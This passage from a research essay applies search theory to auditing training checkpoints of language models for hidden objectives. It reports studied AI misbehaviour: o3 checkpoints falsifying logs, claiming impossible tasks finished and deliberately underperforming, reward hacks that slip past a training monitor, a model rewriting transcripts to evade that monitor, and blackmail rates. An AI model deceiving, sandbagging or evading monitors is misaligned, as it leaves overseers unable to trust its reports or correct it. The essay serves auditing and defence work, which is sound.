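3. At each checkpoint, test whether the planted behaviour is still there and how often it appears.
4. Run the original probe, a refitted one and a realigned one on examples held back from fitting. Use the clean copies to set each threshold so that all three have the same false-alarm rate.
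5. Carry out full audits of a fixed length and record the share p that succeed. If each lasts an hour, the detection rate is w = −ln(1 − p) per hour.
6. Keep a separate rate for each type of objective at each checkpoint, and use the rates for the detector that the real audit will use.

The estimates will be rough. If 12 out of 20 one-hour audits succeed, the estimate of w is 0.92 per hour, and one standard error either way gives a range of 0.67 to 1.24.

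Continuing the training of many copies takes a lot of compute, and grafting could reduce the amount needed. Nutter and colleagues trained one weight change on a base version of OLMo 3 32B and added it to checkpoints from several later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. The strength of the resulting behaviour varied between checkpoints, so an auditor would still have to measure it at each one.

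A grafted objective also skips the training that might have changed it. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues used weights from a model trained on documents about good values. After further training on example answers, that model attempted blackmail in 31.5 percent of tests. When they instead grafted the documents' effect onto a model that had already had the further training, the rate was 1.2 percent. Grafts can show whether a detector works on a given checkpoint, but they may not show much about how an objective and its representation change together.

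### How the planting method affects the result

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a *model organism*. Fine-tuning can damage such a model in ways that change how easy it is to audit. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models that each showed the planted behaviour about 71 percent of the time. The first still chatted normally, while the second had begun to repeat itself. A tool that translates internal activations into words found the behaviour more often in the first. Across 19 small models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a general-knowledge test.

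The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 models with medical biases linked to a patient's race, gender or age. Among the models with a racial bias, a similar tool uncovered more about the bias in those with better medical accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Among the models with a gender bias, it uncovered less in those that were better at chat, with a correlation of −0.40. These are correlations, so an auditor can't use them to correct a detection rate for damage to the model.

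It's better to limit the damage in the first place. Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then moving the weights partway back toward the original model. In one case, keeping 80 percent of the weight change left the bias about as common as before, while the model recovered some of its medical accuracy.

Even a carefully planted objective may leave clearer traces than one that arises in ordinary training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge of their own models. An auditor should therefore treat rates measured on planted objectives as provisional and check how much the search plan changes if the true rates are, say, half as high.

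### Signs that a detector has gone stale

The clearest warning is a drop in the share of known positives that the probe detects. If it caught 80 percent of a fixed set of planted examples at one checkpoint and catches 50 percent at the next, it has become less useful, even if the cause is unknown. Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor must check that the planted behaviour is still there, because a probe can't detect an objective that training has removed.

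A shift in the whole distribution of scores is easier to spot because it shows up on ordinary text without any labels. Suppose scores average 0 on clean material and 3 on positives, both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm threshold is 2. The probe catches 84 percent of positives. If training lowers every score by 1.5, the probe catches only 31 percent, but its AUROC doesn't change, so an auditor who tracked only AUROC would miss the problem. Lowering the threshold by 1.5 fixes it.

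The auditor can also refit the probe and compare the old and new scores on the same examples. If the refitted probe catches planted objectives that the old probe misses, the old probe is stale, and the auditor should repeat any searches that relied on it. If both miss them while the behaviour is still present, the auditor needs a different kind of detector. Agreement between the two probes on unlabelled text is weaker evidence that the old probe still works, since both may miss the same cases.

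## Dividing audit effort among saved checkpoints

An auditor who has chosen the cells, specified a motion law and measured detection rates could compute how long to spend on each checkpoint. Nobody appears to have published such a calculation for a neural network, so the method here is built from search theory, and the numbers in its worked examples are illustrative.

### What developers do with intermediate checkpoints

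Developers already test models partway through training, mainly to find out how capable they are becoming. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), the document released with the two models, describes evaluating several snapshots during training. Anthropic bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Most results in the card come from the final snapshot, but the biology and chemistry experts who tried to misuse the model generally worked with an earlier snapshot that had no safeguards.

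Outside evaluators often receive early checkpoints too, probably because they have to finish their work before release. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI says it gave evaluators early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. OpenAI also says it gave evaluators of GPT-5 secure access to early checkpoints.

These evaluators have little time. SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) assessed an earlier snapshot of the next version, Mythos 5.2. Both METR assessments concerned the model's ability to do AI research, not its objectives.

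Searching checkpoints for an objective is rarer. The o3 study described earlier is one example. Højmark and colleagues argue that developers should audit checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment. Anthropic also monitors the training itself. Its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview describes a monitor that reads the model's attempts at its reinforcement-learning tasks. It covers the time between checkpoints but can catch only what the model does on those tasks.

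### One budget for the whole run

Unlike a helicopter crew, an auditor can return to a saved checkpoint months later, so a single limit on total effort replaces the separate limits for each period. Brown and colleagues outlined this total-budget problem in 1978 but never programmed or tested it.

A planner with one aircraft flight must choose when to use it. For each period, the planner finds the target distribution and works out the best stationary search with all the effort spent in that period, then picks the period with the highest chance of success. An auditor with time to open only one checkpoint can choose it the same way, without the forward–backward algorithm.

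If the auditor can split the hours between checkpoints, the allocation rule uses a single λ for all of them, so a little more effort must be worth the same at every checkpoint the plan searches. If it were worth more at one of them, the auditor would move hours there from the others until the returns were equal. A crew searching at sea can't move hours from one day to another, so an hour can be worth more on Tuesday than on Wednesday.

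Evaluators have this freedom only while they have access to the checkpoints. An evaluator who has a checkpoint for one week and then loses it is in the same position as the crew. If the developer never saved a checkpoint, nobody can later search the model as it was at that point.

### An example with two units of effort

The fog-bank example also applies to checkpoints, with a small change. Suppose a model has a hidden objective that either stays in cell A throughout training (probability 0.6) or is in cell B at an early checkpoint and in cell C by the final one (probability 0.4). A might be a habit of flattering users. B and C might both be an aim of pleasing the grader, which the model mentions in its written reasoning at the early checkpoint but not at the final one. The detection rate is 1 per unit of effort in A and B, and 0.2 in C. The auditor has two units of effort, say two weeks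 of a team's work.

If the developer saved the early checkpoint, effort on A counts equally at either checkpoint. Effort on B counts five times as much as effort on C toward finding the same objective, so the auditor should ignore C. This leaves the same two-cell problem as in the search at sea, so the auditor should put 1.203 units on A and 0.797 on B, which gives a 0.640 chance of finding the objective. The auditor could do all this work at the early checkpoint, since A and B are both there.

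If only the final checkpoint exists, effort on A initially adds 0.6 per unit to the chance of detection, and effort on C adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. After two full units on A, the rate there is still 0.081, so the auditor uses the whole budget on A and never searches C. The chance of detection is 0.6 × (1 − exp(−2)) = 0.519 overall, and zero if the objective is in C. To get back to 0.640 with the final checkpoint alone, the auditor would need about 3.7 units, nearly twice the budget.

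What matters for the second objective is the highest detection rate at any saved checkpoint, whether that checkpoint is early or late:

| Best detection rate for the second objective | Chance of finding the hidden objective with two units |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.519 |
| 0.5 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.739 |

An auditor can correct a timing error more easily than a crew at sea can. If the objective had already reached C when the developer saved the early checkpoint, the plan above does as badly as the crew's did, but the auditor can go back to a checkpoint from before the move if the developer kept one.

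### Which checkpoints to keep

The developer has to decide which checkpoints to save before anybody knows where the objective will be. A checkpoint is worth the amount by which it raises the best achievable chance of detection. For example, suppose the objective is still in A with probability 0.6. With probability 0.2 it is in B only at checkpoint 1, and with probability 0.2 it forms later and is in B only at checkpoint 2. In both of these last two cases it ends up in C.

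| Checkpoints kept besides the final one | Best chance of detection with two units |
|---|---|
| None | 0.519 |
| Checkpoint 1 or checkpoint 2 | 0.545 |
| Both | 0.556 |
| One at which B would hold the objective under either timing | 0.640 |

One well-placed checkpoint is worth much more than two that each cover half of the possibilities. Opening a checkpoint also takes effort, for example to refit a probe. If this takes more than 0.07 units, or 3.5 percent of the budget, the auditor shouldn't open the second extra checkpoint at first. That second checkpoint may still be worth keeping in case the first search fails.

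Storage is probably not the main obstacle. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The checkpoints that developers use to restart training are several times larger because they also include the optimizer state, which an auditor needs only if the audit involves repeating part of the training.

A sensible time to save a checkpoint is just before the developer changes the training recipe, especially before safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compares a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training with the released o3. "Metagaming" means reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model when the task doesn't mention grading or monitoring.

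| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberately scoring badly on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% |

On the first test, an auditor would need four transcripts from the late checkpoint for a 95 percent chance of seeing metagaming at least once, but 110 from the released model. On the last test, the released model is the better place to look. An auditor interested in both tests would want to sample from both checkpoints.

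### From cells to a tested plan

The method has seven steps. They overlap in practice because the fourth has to happen before training and needs at least provisional answers to the first three.

1. **Choose the cells.** Each combines a type of objective with a condition that affects how easy it is to find, such as "seeks the grader's approval and says so". The list also needs cells for an objective that hasn't formed yet, one that training has removed, and anything the auditor hasn't thought of.
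2. **Write several motion scenarios and weight them.** One should have reward-seeking growing through reinforcement learning, as in o3, and another should have it staying flat, as in the attempt to repeat the result on Olmo. At least one should have the objective leaving its easiest cell earlier than expected.
3. **Measure detection rates on planted objectives, separately for each cell and checkpoint.** The rate should describe a whole audit, not just a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent a tool for continuing raw text, and in two thirds of those runs the agent never used it.
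4. **Decide which checkpoints to keep.** For each candidate, compute the best plan with and without it. Keep the one that raises the chance of detection most, then repeat until there is no more room. Checking pairs as well guards against cases where two checkpoints are useful only together.
5. **Allocate the hours.** The total-budget version of the forward–backward algorithm adjusts λ until the plan uses exactly the hours available. For a few dozen cells, standard software for convex problems would also do the job.
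6. **Update after a failed search.** Reweight the paths with Bayes' rule and plan the remaining hours from the result, as Stone and colleagues recommend for wrecks.
7. **Run the whole plan on models with planted objectives.** The auditors shouldn't know what the objectives are, and some should be of kinds that nobody used while developing the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on only six of their 14 behaviours.

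The last step tests the prediction as well as the plan. If the plan is predicted to find planted objectives 64 percent of the time but finds only six of 20, something in the rates or the scenarios is almost certainly wrong, because bad luck alone would produce a result that poor only about once in 500 tries.

An error that changes every rate by the same factor affects the predicted chance of success more than it affects the quality of the plan. Suppose the true rates in the two-unit example are half what the auditor assumed. The original plan then finds the objective 40.3 percent of the time, compared with 40.6 percent for the best plan under the true rates. The original plan is still nearly optimal, but the auditor would report a 64 percent chance of success.

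### When every look has the same blind spot

So far, we have assumed that separate looks fail independently. That is a strong assumption when the auditor uses the same method on every checkpoint, because the method may be unable to detect the objective at all. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance of this, whichever objective the model has. The best plan's chance of success then falls from 0.640 to 0.7 × 0.640 = 0.448, and more effort cannot raise it above 0.7.

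The calculation needs only one more scenario for each objective, with a detection rate of zero at every checkpoint. The airliner's dead beacon was likewise undetectable wherever searchers listened for it.

A failed search should make the auditor more suspicious of the method. After the two units find nothing, the chance that the method is blind rises from 30 to 54 percent. Two more units of the same work would then succeed 29 percent of the time, not the 63 percent an auditor would expect by assuming that the units' results are independent. Two units of a second method at half the speed would succeed almost as often, 28 percent of the time, provided that its own 30 percent chance of blindness is independent of the first method's. At equal speed, the second method would succeed 44 percent of the time. Adding it also raises the maximum chance of detection from 70 to 91 percent.

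Blindness also limits how much a clean audit can show. If the auditor started with even odds that the model had a hidden objective, the failed two-unit search would raise the probability that it has none to 74 percent under independence, but only to 64 percent with the 0.3 chance of blindness. With that chance of blindness, even unlimited effort would not raise the probability above 77 percent.

Anthropic's training monitor is an example of how misses can share a cause. When tested on a varied set of *reward hacks*, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, it detected about 90 percent of them often enough to count as a severe issue. A second look would leave only 1 percent undetected if the misses were random, but they followed a pattern. In one hack, the model gave a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it, and in others it completed only the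 part of the task that would count toward the score. A model that aims for the grader's approval might do this at every checkpoint, and the monitor would probably miss it every time.

An audit's blind spots may stay unknown until an incident reveals them. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing before release did not predict misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

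Changing the tool can help far more than repeating the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues built several models that are biased against regulating AI. Using ordinary chat, the auditing agent found the bias in one of these models in only one of 16 runs. At that rate, four runs would find it about 23 percent of the time. When the agent also had a tool that describes the model's activations in words, it found the bias in 14 of 16 runs.

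That tool didn't help with models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and neither did any of the other tools that look inside the model. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation did work, producing users who said they were from Anthropic. With it, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

An auditor can roughly estimate the chance of blindness by counting the planted objectives that a method misses in nearly every run. Planted objectives may leave clearer traces than natural ones, so the true chance could be higher.

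### Whether the objective is still there at the end

Finding an objective at an early checkpoint shows that training produced it, but the released model may not have it. Later training might have removed it or only made it harder to see. In the log-falsification test, o3's dishonest actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent between the late checkpoint and release, and its metagaming also fell. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to state its reasoning about the grader.

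An auditor who cares only about the released model should spend less effort on early B. Suppose later training removes half of the objectives that were in B and moves the other half to C. The objectives that survive are then in A with probability 0.6 and on the path from B to C with probability 0.2. To have the best chance of finding a surviving objective, the auditor should spend 0.451 units on early B instead of 0.797, and the rest on A. A developer who wants to know what the training process tends to produce should keep the original plan, because a removed objective may return in the next run.

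After the auditor finds the objective in B, there is a 50 percent chance that it is now in C. If five more units of effort on C find nothing, that chance falls only to 27 percent, because C is so hard to search. But the early find should make the search of C easier, because the auditor now knows what to look for and has examples of it. Similarly, OpenAI is using models' open metagaming to check new detection methods while the reasoning is still easy to read.

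Finding nothing in an early checkpoint provides little evidence about the final model, because the objective may form or grow later, as reward-seeking did in o3. For the release decision, the auditor therefore has to reserve some effort for the final checkpoint, even when an earlier one is easier to search. The two-unit example avoided this problem only because its motion law ruled out late arrivals.

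### When an audit changes the training

Brown assumes that the target doesn't react to the search. That holds for a life raft, but a model may change after an audit because the developer will want to fix whatever the audit finds. The probability that the target moves from one cell to another then depends on where the auditor looked and what they found.

The original plan remains valid as long as the developer changes nothing until an audit finds something, because the plan is already designed for the case where every search so far has failed. It may no longer be valid after the first find, or after a false alarm that leads the developer to change the training.

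Suppose an audit finds an objective in B, and the developer retrains the model. The auditor thinks it equally likely that retraining removed the objective or left it in B. After spending two more units of effort on B and finding nothing, the auditor is 88 percent sure the objective is gone. But if retraining changed the motion law so that any surviving objective moves to C, the correct probability is still 50 percent, because searching B can't find an objective in C.

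This is most likely to happen if the developer trains directly against the detector. Anthropic tested how easily Mythos Preview could get around its training monitor by asking the model to rewrite transcripts of reward hacks. With one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1 and 60 percent, but every hack still counted as a severe issue. With 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40 percent of the hacks below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against the monitor, but the result shows a risk for developers who do.

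Anthropic tries to keep its audits separate from the fixes. When an audit finds a problem, researchers build a simple test that recreates it and use that test to adjust the fix. The training data for the fix come from a third source. Researchers don't use the original audit while developing the fix, so it can serve as a fresh check afterward. This process took several months for blackmail by AI agents.

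The separation isn't complete, because audit findings still influence training indirectly. A technical error also let the programs that calculate rewards see the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company later paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a new monitor, which it modified so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it.

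Tests can also lose their independence when developers use them to guide fixes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally and that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and used what it had learned to improve the model. This closes a known gap, but a test that has guided a fix is weaker evidence that the fix worked. Before using such a test in a search plan, an auditor should measure its detection rate again on models trained after the fix.

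The simplest way to keep the motion law fixed is to audit the saved checkpoints after the run ends, when the results can affect only the next run. But a problem that was visible in the first week would then keep shaping the model until the last week. As a compromise, a developer could act on some audits during training and withhold the results of others until the end, using different tools and people for each set. The second set would still need new motion scenarios after every change to the training, including one in which the fix moved the objective somewhere harder to search.
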